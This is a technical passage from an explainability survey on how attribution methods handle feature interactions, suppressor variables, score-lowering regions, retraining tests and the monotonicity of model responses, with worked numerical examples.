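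ArchDetect assumes that visible and hidden regions do not jointly create interactions among more than three regions. Suppose that revealing a, b and c together raises the model's output from 0 to 1, but only while d and e are both hidden. No pair interacts when all other regions are hidden, and only d and e interact when all others are visible. ArchDetect therefore groups d with e and leaves a, b and c separate. Every attribution score it reports is zero, so it misses the joint effect of a, b and c.

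Tsang and colleagues used a ResNet-152 image classifier to compare each method's scores for image segments with human labels of which segments belonged to the predicted object. Archipelago's scores had an area under the ROC curve of 0.919, against 0.786 for integrated gradients and 0.530 for the Shapley interaction index. This comparison measures how well the scores agree with people's judgments rather than how faithful they are to the model, as does the box test that RISE was meant to replace.

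### Tests with a known XOR

Synthetic data let researchers compare an explanation with the true rule. In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) generated ten random features and made the label depend on the product of the first two. Each of these two features alone is independent of the label, as in XOR. They trained a neural network on the data and checked how highly each method ranked the two relevant features. DeepLIFT, SHAP and their own method, L2X, did best.

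Later work uses a similar series of data sets. As Ellinson and colleagues define them, the label in Syn1 depends on x₁x₂ and the label in Syn2 on a sum of four squares, which has no interactions. In Syn4 the sign of an eleventh feature determines which of the two rules applies. *Bayesian Importance of Features (BIF)* (2020) reports these scores, out of 100, for detecting the relevant features:

| Method | Syn1 (product) | Syn2 (squares) | Syn4 (switch) |
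|---|---|---|---|
| BIF, with sampling | 100 | 100 | 81.9 |
| L2X | 100 | 100 | 66.0 |
| SHAP | 98.8 | 98.9 | 59.1 |
| INVASE | 100 | 100 | 57.3 |
| LIME | 100 | 100 | 29.8 |

The product was no harder than the squares, even for LIME, which fits an additive model. At a typical input both x₁ and x₂ differ from zero, so changing either one changes the product, and both get sizeable scores. This makes two interacting features easy to find in this setting, but a method can list both without showing that they work only together. The switch is harder because the correct list differs from one input to the next.

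A test that compares the scores themselves needs a rule for sharing credit. *XAI-Units* (2025) includes a model in which one feature switches the weight of another, and defines a feature's true importance as the drop in output when that feature returns to its baseline. If the weight switches from 0 to 1 and both features equal 1, the model is an AND. Each feature then has a true importance of 1, even though the total output is 1. Shapley values of ½ and ½ would count as errors, although they follow from an equally reasonable rule.

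*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) tests interaction scores directly. One of its eight scenarios is an XOR of two features plus half of a third. The paper runs every scenario on both the true function and a model fitted to data, because a fitted model may not have learned the interaction. Any error on the true function must come from the explanation method.

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) placed a T-shaped and an L-shaped block at fixed positions on a noisy background in each image. Each shape could be lighter or darker than its surroundings, and the class depended on whether one was lighter and the other darker. The neural networks classified at least 99.9% of the images correctly. Clark and colleagues then measured how much of the importance assigned by 16 attribution methods fell on the two shapes.

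PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which learn typical input patterns from the data, did best on this XOR task. On smooth, correlated backgrounds, nearly all the other methods did worse than a Laplace filter, an edge detector that does not use the classifier. Here too, a method can succeed by locating both shapes without detecting that they interact.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, report that their newer method, PatternLocal, clearly outperforms LIME, gradient methods and edge filters on the XOR images. PatternLocal starts from a local linear explanation such as LIME's and keeps only the features that vary together with that explanation's output in nearby training data. They tuned the methods' settings against the known positions of the shapes in separate validation images, which would not be possible for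 ordinary photographs.

Both image studies penalise importance given to "suppressor variables". These features have no statistical link to the class but help the model cancel noise, such as a background pixel that shares its noise with a pixel of the shape. They differ from suppressive regions, whose presence lowers the score.

An XOR example by Gjølbye and colleagues shows how much depends on this definition. The class is the sign of the product of two signals. The first feature contains one signal plus some noise, the second contains the other signal minus the same noise, and the third contains only the noise. The ideal classifier uses the sign of

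(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃)

PatternLocal gives x₃ an importance of zero, which Gjølbye and colleagues consider correct because x₃ carries no information about the class. But a deletion test would rate x₃ as essential to the prediction when both signals are 1 and the noise is 2. The features are then 3, −1 and 2, and the product is 1. Setting x₃ to zero changes the product to −3 and reverses the classification.

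## What goes wrong when a region lowers the score?

Revealing the fence in the dog photograph lowers the score for "dog" by 0.20. The model may treat a fence as evidence against a dog. The fence may instead support another class, which takes probability away from "dog". Or the model may use the fence to correct a misleading signal elsewhere in the photograph. Any of the three could produce this negative marginal gain, and its size does not show which one did.

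### Evidence against the target, or for a rival

A network can learn to treat the absence of something as evidence for a class, which *What is Missing?* (2026) calls an encoded absence. If the absence of a fence supports "dog", a visible fence lowers the "dog" score and gets a negative attribution. Attributions for a dog photograph without a fence don't reveal this, because attribution methods score only what is in the picture. *What is Missing?* therefore recommends also computing attributions for a class on images of other things. It warns that noisy gradients can produce negative values too, so a negative attribution alone does not establish an encoded absence.

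Support for a rival class works through the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum over all classes. A region can therefore lower the probability of "dog" without lowering its logit, as in this invented example with two classes:

| Effect of revealing the region | "Dog" logit | "Cat" logit | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
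| None (region still hidden) | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.88 |
| Counts against "dog" | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.62 |
| Supports "cat" | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.62 |
| Supports both, but "cat" more | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.73 |

The last row is what Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, a paper from the AAAI conference in 2026, call a weak positive contributor. Such a region raises the target's logit but lowers its probability. They prove that this happens whenever

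exp(rise in the target's logit) < weighted average of exp(rise in each rival's logit)

where each rival's weight is its share of the probability that the target leaves over while the region is hidden. Suppose "dog" has 0.60, "cat" 0.30 and "fox" 0.10, and a region adds 0.5, 1 and 0 to their logits. The left side is 1.65 and the right side is 0.75 × 2.72 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.29, so the probability of "dog" falls, to 0.52.

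Recording logits instead of probabilities does not fully separate the two causes. The two rows with a probability of 0.62 differ only by a shift of 1.5 in both logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the standard training loss depends only on the probabilities. With two classes, training therefore barely constrains the shift that distinguishes evidence against "dog" from evidence for "cat". With more classes, comparing the "dog" logit with each of the others helps tell the two causes apart. Evidence against "dog" lowers its logit relative to every other class, while evidence for "cat" lowers it relative to "cat" alone.

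### A feature that cancels noise

Suppressor variables, the noise-cancelling features in the XOR image studies, can lower a score too. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, start from an example that Haufe and colleagues published in 2014. The label z is either 1 or −1, and η is random noise unrelated to it:

x₁ = z + η

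x₂ = η

The linear model x₁ − x₂ recovers the label exactly, although x₂ alone is no better than guessing.

For an input with z = 1 and noise η = 0.5, with hidden features set to zero, the model outputs 0 when both features are hidden, 1.5 when only x₁ is visible, −0.5 when only x₂ is visible and 1.0 when both are visible. Revealing x₂ lowers the output by 0.5 in either order, so x₂ is a suppressive region for this input, but its value is not evidence against the class. If the noise were −0.5, revealing x₂ would raise the output by 0.5, and over many inputs its average gain is zero for both classes.

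Wilming and colleagues generalise this to noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ in the two features and a correlation of c between them. The best linear classifier then has weights in the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights, scaled to unit length, are 0.70 for x₁ and −0.71 for x₂. The uninformative feature, x₂, has the slightly larger weight in magnitude.

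They then worked out how much importance common attribution methods would assign to each feature. A simple version of pixel flipping, which sets a feature's weight to zero, gives x₂ an importance of 0.25 in this example and x₁ an importance of 1.02. SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations also assign importance to x₂. The methods that assign x₂ no importance all use statistics of the training data. One of them, the pattern method, uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which is zero for x₂.

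Whether x₂ lowers the score also depends on the mask. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, and the mask fills in a hidden feature with values that are plausible given the visible one. With x₁ = 1.5 visible, the average output is 0.91, and revealing x₂ = 0.5 raises it to 1. Under this mask, x₂ cannot lower the score for the true class, because the output with both features visible is the maximum possible.

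### Should a suppressor variable count as important?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, which they call the statistical association property. Their medical example is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to adjust the baseline. A doctor who sees a high importance for age could wrongly conclude that age is linked to the disease. Deletion tests don't catch this error, because removing a suppressor variable such as age makes the model's predictions worse.

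The criterion can reject useful features when they work only in combination. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example in which each of two features has zero importance alone but matters once the other is known, as with the two bits of an XOR. A test of single features against the label would discard both. *cc-Shapley* instead describes suppression as collider bias, an association that appears only after conditioning on a common effect. In the linear example, x₁ is the common effect of the label and the noise. Once x₁ is known to be 0.5, x₂ identifies the label, because x₂ = 1.5 means the label is −1 and x₂ = −0.5 means it is 1.

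Part of this dispute is about what an explanation should describe. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes influence on the model's decision from a statistical relation to the target. An insertion curve measures influence, so the gain of −0.5 for x₂ is correct as a measure of influence but not as a fact about the label. As Haufe and colleagues point out, the same weights would have a different meaning if the features were independent, since each would then contribute its own information about the label. Querying the model therefore can't distinguish a suppressor variable from direct evidence against the class, and the training data is needed to do so.

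The size of an attribution does not show a feature's role either. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell 4,800 cat photographs from 4,800 dog photographs, using three versions of the data. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. The networks trained on the uneven version relied on the watermark, since their area under the ROC curve fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer tracked the class. But five attribution methods marked the watermark as important in all three cases. Its presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance of that area, while its relation to the class during training explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues took absolute values before averaging, so their result does not show whether the watermark raised or lowered any score.

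### Signed and absolute rankings

Taking absolute values changes the ranking of regions as well as the heatmap. In the dog photograph, the head, paw and fence have effects of 0.50, 0.10 and −0.20. Ranking by signed effect puts the fence last, while ranking by absolute value puts it second.

| Ranking | Insertion scores | Insertion area | Deletion scores | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed: head, paw, fence | 0.70, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10, 0.00, 0.20 | 0.10 |
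| Absolute: head, fence, paw | 0.70, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.20 |

The absolute ranking does worse on both tests, though it correctly places the fence above the paw, which affects the output less. The signed ranking is the one to use for finding regions that support "dog", while the absolute ranking is for finding everything the model is sensitive to.

Some regions can raise or lower the score, depending on which other regions are present. Cai and colleagues give the example of (x₁ − x₂)² at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, which has the same four values as the XOR with hidden bits set to 0. Integrated gradients assigns zero to both features. Cai and colleagues suggest that such cancellation may be one reason the method did poorly on the Swin Transformer, an image classifier. Its score for separating influential pixels from irrelevant ones was 3.3 on Swin, compared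 with 21.5 on a ResNet-50. Adding noise along the integration path raised the Swin score to 30.1, which they attribute to averaging over several paths. That explanation doesn't work for their own example, because the two features are interchangeable and their signed attributions still average to zero.

### The sign problem in retraining tests

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", was designed to avoid testing a model on damaged images unlike those it was trained on. It removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image, trains a new model on what remains and measures its accuracy. If the ranking is good, removing those pixels should remove the useful information and leave the new model with low accuracy. When Hooker and colleagues introduced the test in 2019, many popular attribution methods did no better than random removal.

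Cai and colleagues trace this partly to what they call the "Sign issue". Removing the highest signed attributions first leaves the most negative ones, which can be highly informative, in place. Suppose 90 of 100 wolf photographs and 60 of 100 dog photographs contain snow, so that snow counts for "wolf" and against "dog". Highest-first removal takes the snow out of the wolf photographs and leaves it in the dog photographs. The share of photographs with snow that show dogs rises from 40% to 100%, so the new model can use snow to recognise dogs.

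They state as a theorem that the information carried by such a shared feature always rises, but the proof relies on a first-order approximation that can fail. For example, suppose there are three equally common classes, and a feature appears in every image of a rival class, 1% of the target's images and none of the third class. Highest-first removal then nearly eliminates the feature, and its information about the target falls from 0.23 bits to 0.005. The effect is strongest for features that the target and the rival share widely.

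The experiments used three image datasets with ten classes each and removed 90% of the pixels. With integrated gradients as the explanation, the retrained models reached these accuracies, in per cent:

| Pixels that remain | MNIST | CIFAR10 | STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 78.6 | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Lowest-ranked 10% (ROAR) | 97.0 | 79.5 | 60.7 |
| Highest-ranked 10% | 99.0 | 83.9 | 72.0 |

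On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a model retrained on the pixels that ROAR leaves behind reaches almost the same accuracy as one retrained on the pixels it treats as most important. The extended version of *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) shows why for two digits, where the negative pixels of a 7 form a 1 and those of a 9 form a 4. On all three datasets, removing pixels ranked by plain or smoothed gradients also left accuracy higher than removing pixels at random.

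The pattern of removed pixels may also contribute to these high accuracies. The explanation is computed for a particular class, so the pattern may reveal that class regardless of what the remaining pixels contain. The comparison in the table cannot separate this effect from the sign problem.

The obvious fix is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their attributions before removing them. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a kite and report that, with full retraining, it gave an accuracy 6% below random removal. Their systematic tests also used absolute rankings but retrained only the final layer, which takes less compute. With integrated gradients, accuracy on MNIST was 11.4%, compared with 32.9% for random removal. The gap was much smaller on STL10 (13.2% against 15.3%), and on CIFAR10 the explanation did slightly worse than random (19.7% against 19.1%). The sign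 of the attributions clearly matters on MNIST, but these results don't show how much of ROAR's poor results it explains elsewhere.

### What search methods do with harmful regions

LiMA fills the bottom of its ranking by taking a pool of up to eight regions with the smallest gains and picking the one that gives the lowest objective when combined with the regions already at the bottom. If the objective were the plain two-sided score, this would be the same as keeping the best possible set at the top, because the scores of a set and its complement always add up to the same total. LiMA's unequal weights make this equivalence only approximate. Chen and colleagues describe the regions at the bottom as "non-critical or potentially counterproductive", so a region ranked there may be harmless, like a patch of sky, or may lower the score, like a fence.

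The importance scores assigned afterwards also don't distinguish regions that raise the score from regions that lower it. The top region gets a fixed starting value, and each later region gets the previous region's value minus the absolute change in the two-sided score. For the dog response, the changes are 0.20 for the paw and −0.40 for the fence, so if the head starts at 1.00, the paw gets 0.80 and the fence 0.40. Without the absolute value, the fence would get 1.20 and appear more important than the head. But a region that raised the score by 0.40 in the fence's place would also get 0.40, and a patch of sky that changed nothing after the paw would get 0.80, the same as the paw.

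PhaseWin has a rule for dropping regions with tiny gains. As long as the largest gain in a phase is positive, the rule also removes every region with a negative gain, even one that would have become helpful later.

In Visual Precision Search, Chen and colleagues blame falling detection scores on regions that count against the decision. In the supplement, they expect this effect to be more pronounced when the decision is wrong, and suggest that leaving out those regions could correct the decision. They also note that a coarse region can mix helpful and harmful parts, which distorts the direction of its effect.

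A detection score can also fall when box overlap drops, because the score is confidence multiplied by overlap. Suppose the model detects a dog with a confidence of 0.80 and an overlap of 0.95, for a score of 0.76. Revealing a second dog beside it might raise the confidence to 0.85 but stretch the box over both animals, reducing the overlap to 0.60. The score would then fall to 0.51 despite the higher confidence.

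### When part of an image beats the whole

In the ImageNet tests by Gu and colleagues, subsets that outscore the full image, as the dog's head and paw do, are common enough to affect averages. They report the highest score that each ranking reaches at any step, averaged over photographs. Every ranking ends with the full image, so this figure cannot be lower than the full images' average score. On CLIP ViT-L/14 it was 0.908 for a plain gradient map and 0.971 for greedy search. The full images therefore averaged at most 0.908, and greedy search's best subsets beat them by at least 0.06 on average. On a ResNet-101 the gap is at least 0.13.

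One reading is that the search has isolated the real evidence by leaving out distracting regions. Chen and colleagues apply this reading to misclassified images, where they look for a small region that switches the prediction to the correct class. With the other regions masked, the model does give the right answer. On misclassified images, LiMA's average highest confidence was 86.1% higher than that of the best earlier methods.

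Alternatively, the model may be wrongly confident about the subset, perhaps because it looks unlike anything in the training data. The linear example shows that this can happen even when the subset contains the only informative feature. With z = 1 and η = 0.5, x₁ alone scores 1.5 and the full input scores 1.0, but the extra 0.5 is noise. With z = −1 and η = 1.5, the full input correctly scores −1, but x₁ alone scores 0.5. A search for evidence of class 1 would therefore find a subset that scores higher than the full input and reverses a correct prediction.

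Another reason for caution is that setting a suitable share of an image's pixels to zero at random can increase a network's activation, as *Sampling Matters in Explanations* (2025) reports. If the pixels' contributions just added up, and the full image scored higher than the empty one, random removal would lower the score on average. Nothing selected the harmful pixels, so the increase must come from interactions or from the zeros themselves. A search adds to the problem by favoring candidates that look better because of random error. If masking introduces random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a search picks the best of 50 equally good candidates, the winner will look about 0.045 better than it is.

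Correcting a misclassified image is weaker evidence for the first reading than it seems, because the person running the search supplies the correct label. A fair control would run the same search on the same image for several wrong classes. If the search raised their scores just as easily, the switch to the correct class would mainly show that the search is flexible. Gu and colleagues already search for both the true class and the wrongly predicted one on 2,000 misclassified photographs per model, so the control would only require adding classes that are neither.

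## Can monotonicity hold on average when it fails for single inputs?

A falling score does not by itself mean that a model has made a mistake, because even an ideal predictor's score would sometimes fall. Suppose a predictor knows the true probability of "dog" given any visible part of an image. Before a new region appears, its current probability is already an average over everything that region might show:

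P(dog, given A) = sum over b of P(b, given A) × P(dog, given A and b)

where A is the visible part and b is one possible content of the new region. The expected change is therefore zero. If the probability is 0.50 and the new region will raise it to 0.80 half the time, it must fall to an average of 0.20 the other half. Such a response can be monotone on every input only if no region ever changes it.

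The balance changes if the target is each image's true class instead of a fixed class. When the region raises "dog" to 0.80, 80% of those images show dogs, and when it lowers "dog" to 0.20, 80% of those images show something else. The probability of the true class therefore rises to 0.80 for four images in five and falls to 0.20 for the fifth. The average is 0.68, so the region helps over the whole data set.

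### Information about the label

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) measures the predictive power of a set of features by how much seeing them reduces a model's average loss over the data. It hides the other features by averaging the model's output over values that are plausible given the visible ones. With the standard classification loss, an ideal classifier's predictive power equals the mutual information between the visible features and the label, which is how much those features reduce uncertainty about the label. In the dog example, the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.72, so the new region supplies 0.28 bits.

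Adding features never reduces mutual information. Covert and colleagues' importance measure, SAGE, uses Shapley weights to average how much each feature adds to predictive power, so its values are never negative for an ideal classifier.

Covert and colleagues only "generally expect" more features to help a trained model. An overconfident model can do worse on average when it sees more. For example, if a model outputs 0.99 and 0.01 where the true probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20, revealing the region raises its average loss from 1 bit to 1.34 bits.

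Monotonicity on average can also fail because of how the hidden features are filled in. Plausible values are hard to generate, so in practice Covert and colleagues draw hidden features from their overall distribution, ignoring the visible ones. In the earlier suppressor example, the model recovers the label by subtracting the noise x₂ from x₁. If x₁ is drawn without regard to x₂, revealing x₂ alone raises the mean squared error from 1 to 1 plus the variance of the noise. With plausible values, the error stays at 1.

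The mutual information between a set of inputs and the output never falls as inputs are added, but an input can add more information to a larger set than to a smaller one. In *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012, first presented in 2005), Krause and Guestrin asked which sensors in a building would reveal most about its temperatures. They wanted the 63% guarantee for greedy selection, which relies on diminishing returns. The XOR of two independent fair bits is a counterexample to diminishing returns, because each bit alone carries 0 bits of information about the output and the two together carry 1.

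They prove that returns do diminish when the observations are independent given the target. The information that a sensor X adds to the sensors A is

gain of X given A = H(X, given A) − H(X, given A and the target)

where H is the remaining uncertainty. Under this condition the second term does not depend on A, and the first can only shrink as A grows. For example, if two sensors each match a yes-or-no label 80% of the time and err independently, the first adds 0.28 bits and the second 0.18.

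Independence without conditioning on the target has the opposite effect. The first term is constant and the second shrinks, so gains never decrease, as with the two XOR bits. Photographs are unlikely to satisfy either condition exactly, because neighbouring patches resemble each other even among pictures of the same class, such as dogs.

### Explanations of one prediction and of all predictions

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, found a similar contrast for explanations that come with a provable guarantee. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values are enough to preserve a prediction, and a contrastive reason is a set whose variation changes it. For a classifier f, an input x and a random input z from the data distribution, they define

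sufficiency of S = probability that f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on S

contrast of S = probability that f(z) ≠ f(x), given that z agrees with x outside S

S is a local reason for x if the probability reaches a chosen threshold δ. S is a global reason if the probability averaged over all inputs x reaches δ.

Local sufficiency is a response G whose target is the predicted class and whose mask fills in plausible values. It can fall. Bassan and colleagues use a model that outputs 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1, with all four inputs equally likely. At the input (0, 1), revealing x₁ = 0 lowers the sufficiency from 0.75 to 0.50. Working out the other three inputs shows how the average still rises:

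| Input | Output | Nothing revealed | x₁ revealed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.75 | +0.125 |

Bassan and colleagues prove that global sufficiency never falls, for any classifier and any data distribution. For given values of the visible features, the average sufficiency is the sum of the squared class probabilities. Revealing another feature splits each probability into several values that average to the old one, as with the ideal predictor, and the average of their squares is at least the square of their average. With two classes and a feature that is 0 or 1, the gain is

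2 × p × (1 − p) × (g₁ − g₀)²

averaged over the visible values. Here p is the probability that the feature is 1, and g₁ and g₀ are the probabilities of class 1 when it is 1 and when it is 0. For x₁ in the table this gives 2 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.125.

If the features are independent, global sufficiency is also supermodular. Revealing a second feature, which is 1 with probability q, raises the first feature's gain by

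2 × p × (1 − p) × q × (1 − q) × (g₁₁ − g₁₀ − g₀₁ + g₀₀)²

again averaged over the visible values. The bracket has the form of a pairwise interaction, with the values 1 and 0 in place of visible and hidden. Squaring removes its sign, so redundancy and synergy both produce increasing returns. The two features of the "or" model are redundant at (1, 1), yet globally the first adds 0.125 and the second 0.25. Supermodularity of the global value is therefore no evidence that a model combines its features synergistically.

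Correlated features can reverse the pattern. In another of their examples, the model outputs x₁, and x₂ is correlated with x₁. Revealing x₂ adds 0.08 if it is revealed first, but nothing if x₁ is already visible.

Global contrast equals 1 minus the global sufficiency of the complementary set. It therefore never falls as the set grows, and it is submodular when the features are independent.

The local versions have none of these properties, even with independent features. For the model "(x₁ or x₂) and x₃" at the input (1, 1, 1), revealing x₁ first adds 1/8 to the sufficiency, while revealing it after x₂ adds nothing and revealing it after x₃ adds 1/4. The gain from a feature can therefore shrink or grow when another feature is already revealed. Local contrast can also fall when more features vary. In the "or" model at (0, 1), varying x₂ alone changes the output half the time, but varying both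 features changes it only a quarter of the time.

### How hard it is to find a small reason

A simple search for a small reason starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one whose removal leaves the value highest, as long as the value stays at or above δ. If the value is monotone, no proper subset of the resulting set reaches δ, because each one is contained in a set that lacks just one of the remaining features, and all of those sets score below δ.

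Without monotonicity, the search can stop much too early. Suppose a model outputs "same" when two bits match, and each bit is 1 in 10% of the data, independently of the other. At the input (1, 1), the sufficiency is 1 with both bits visible, 0.10 with one and 0.82 with none. With δ = 0.80, the search keeps both bits because removing either one lowers the sufficiency to 0.10, even though the empty set qualifies.

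Bassan and colleagues prove that the search finds a minimal global reason in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, if the distribution is a fixed data set. Evaluating a set then only requires comparing pairs of rows. They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find minimal local reasons for neural networks or tree ensembles unless P = NP. Arenas and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that local sufficient reasons are hard to minimise even for a single decision tree.

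The hardness proof uses a data set containing a single point of all zeros, so every hidden feature becomes zero and the proof applies directly to attribution with a black mask. The input is all ones. The network outputs 1 if every feature is 1 or if the features satisfy a logical formula, which the all-ones input does not satisfy. If some other assignment satisfies the formula, revealing only the features that are 1 in that assignment keeps the output at 1, so the full set is not minimal. If no assignment satisfies it, only the full set does. An algorithm that found minimal reasons would therefore decide whether any given formula can be satisfied, which is an NP-complete problem.

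Finding the smallest reason is harder than finding a minimal one. For global contrastive reasons, Bassan and colleagues show that greedy addition finds a reason whose size is within a factor on the order of ln |D| of the smallest, where |D| is the number of rows in the data set. For global sufficient reasons, the factor has an extra term that depends on the curvature. For local reasons, no bounded factor is possible unless P = NP, even with one row.

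Both global bounds also assume independent features, which is poorly suited to a fixed data set. If n features each vary and are exactly independent, every combination of their values must occur, so the data set needs at least 2ⁿ rows and ln |D| is at least 0.69n. A bound of that size adds little, because keeping all n features already gives a reason at most n times the size of the smallest one. A sharper form of the bound, which uses the values of single features, may still be informative.

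The global results also suit tabular data better than photographs. A global reason uses the same set of positions for every input, but the top-left patch shows something different in each photograph. Two photographs rarely share an identical patch, so if we matched on one visible patch, usually only the original photograph would match. Almost any single region would then count as fully sufficient.

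### When a sufficient set stays sufficient

When δ = 1, a locally sufficient set of regions stays sufficient as more regions are added. If the dog's head fixes the prediction however the other regions are filled, then the head and fence together also fix it, because the fillings that remain are among those already covered. More generally, the lowest score over all fillings never falls as regions appear, since fewer fillings remain to choose from. Using this worst-case score as the response therefore guarantees monotonicity for every image and model.

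The drawback is that the worst-case score may stay near zero until most of the image is visible. Bassan and colleagues report the corresponding criticism that strict reasons can become too large to be informative.

With a lower threshold, enlarging a set can make it insufficient. At δ = 0.75, the empty set is a sufficient reason for the "or" model's output at (0, 1), but x₁ alone is not. The same can happen when sufficiency is tested with one fixed mask. If a score of 0.70 is enough to decide "dog", the head and paw are sufficient with a score of 0.80, but adding the fence lowers the score to 0.60, which is below the threshold.

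A certificate can limit how much added regions matter. Xue, Alur and Wong developed such stability guarantees in 2023 with a technique called multiplicative smoothing, and Jin and colleagues followed with probabilistic guarantees in 2025. The basic idea is to make many copies of the image, keep each visible region in a copy with probability λ, and average the model's class probabilities over the copies. A newly added region appears in only a share λ of the copies. It can change a class probability by at most 1 in each of those, so it shifts the average by at most λ. The leading class's margin over any other class then shrinks by at most 2λ per region, and the prediction survives any r added regions if

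2λr < margin

With λ = 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, the certificate covers adding any two regions. To cover every addition up to the full image, a 10-region explanation of a 50-region image would need λ below 0.0125, even with the largest possible margin of 1. Copies of the full image would then show fewer than one region on average. The certificate applies to the averaged model rather than the original, and it still allows the score to fall by as much as λ with each added region.

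A probabilistic guarantee requires only that most additions leave the prediction unchanged, which we can check by sampling. If none of 150 random additions changes the prediction, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of such additions would change it.

### Averaging over sets of the same size

Monotonicity can also hold on average for a single input, if the average runs over different sets of visible regions. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, use this property to prove that a network's output depends on only a few interactions. Their interactions are the group effects in the insertion-area formula by Hama and colleagues. The proof has three conditions:

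1. No group of more than M regions has an interaction of its own.
2. The average response over all sets of m regions never falls as m grows.
3. Hiding regions does not lower the average too steeply. The average rise above the fully masked score with m′ regions visible is at least (m′/m)ᵖ times the average rise with m regions visible, for some constant p and every m′ up to m.

Under these conditions, the upper bound on the number of large interactions grows as a power of the number of regions n, not as 2ⁿ. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put the exponent at 1.9 to 2.2 in practice in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*. The bound is much weaker if positive and negative interactions nearly cancel.

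Average monotonicity is far easier to satisfy than monotonicity over sets. The dog response satisfies it even though the fence lowers the score in every context, because the average score rises from 0.20 with no regions visible to 0.33 with one, 0.47 with two and 0.60 with all three. Any additive response also satisfies it as long as the full image scores at least as high as the empty one. Ren, Gao and colleagues rely on the average because, as they acknowledge, adding particular regions can lower the score.

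Ren, Gao and colleagues tested the condition on three language models with 1,000 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension data set. Each model predicted the next word of a passage. The researchers chose ten meaningful words in the passage and measured the log-odds of the target word with each of the 1,024 possible subsets of those words masked, leaving the rest of the passage visible. They counted an interaction as large if it was at least 5% as strong as the strongest one.

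| Model | Passages with a monotone average | Large interactions in those passages | Large interactions in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.87% | 29.1 | 42.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.52% | 50.7 | 79.7 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.46% | 30.2 | 65.9 |

The passages that failed the condition had more large interactions, but still far fewer than the 1,023 possible. The theorem may cover some of these passages too, because its proof uses average monotonicity only for the weaker fact that the average response never drops below the fully masked score.

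The shares in the table probably overstate how monotone the models are. Ren, Gao and colleagues discarded passages in which revealing all ten words raised the log-odds by less than a threshold of between 1 and 3, depending on the model. A curve that must end well above its starting point is more likely to rise at every step. The test also makes only ten comparisons per passage, whereas ten words have 5,120 marginal gains, so a passage can pass the test even if many of its gains are negative.

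Ren and colleagues exclude parity, among other cases, because its average response need not rise steadily. They trained a small network to decide whether a sequence of ten bits contains an odd number of ones, and found values of p between 9.9 and 19.7, compared with around 0.9 to 1.5 for the language models.

Even a network with few interactions can have a non-monotone response, because some of them may be negative. In a network that classified three-dimensional scans of motorbikes, the interaction between the light and the front wheel usually raised the score, but the interaction among the front wheel, the middle of the frame and the back of the frame usually lowered it.

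## How often do vision models violate the assumptions?

Nobody appears to have published how often marginal gains are negative or interactions are positive in a random sample of contexts for any vision model. Existing experiments support some lower bounds. With CLIP ViT-L/14, for example, at least 6% of correctly classified ImageNet photographs contain a subset of regions that scores higher than the full photograph. For misclassified photographs, with the true class as the target, the share is at least 42%.

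### Ways to count violations

Sampling is the most direct way to measure how often a model violates the assumptions. To estimate the share of negative gains, an experimenter picks a random region and a random set of other regions, then measures the model's response to the set with and without that region. Each gain takes two evaluations, and each pairwise interaction takes four. With 50 regions there are about 28 quadrillion gains, but a random sample of 1,000 is enough to estimate a share of 10% to within about two percentage points.

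The measured frequency of violations depends on how the experimenter draws the sets of visible regions. Tossing a coin to decide whether to show each region nearly always reveals about half of the image, but an insertion curve also passes through sets of 2 regions and of 48. Drawing the number of visible regions first, and then the regions themselves, covers all sizes equally. Counting violations also requires a threshold for how far the output must fall, because a fall of 0.0001 and a fall of 0.50 are both negative gains.

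Greedy search on G already produces many of these numbers. Ranking 50 regions requires 1,275 marginal gains, and comparing each remaining region's gain before and after every pick gives 1,225 interactions. These come only from contexts on the greedy path, so they are not a random sample. Still, for a given image, one negative gain disproves monotonicity and one positive interaction disproves submodularity.

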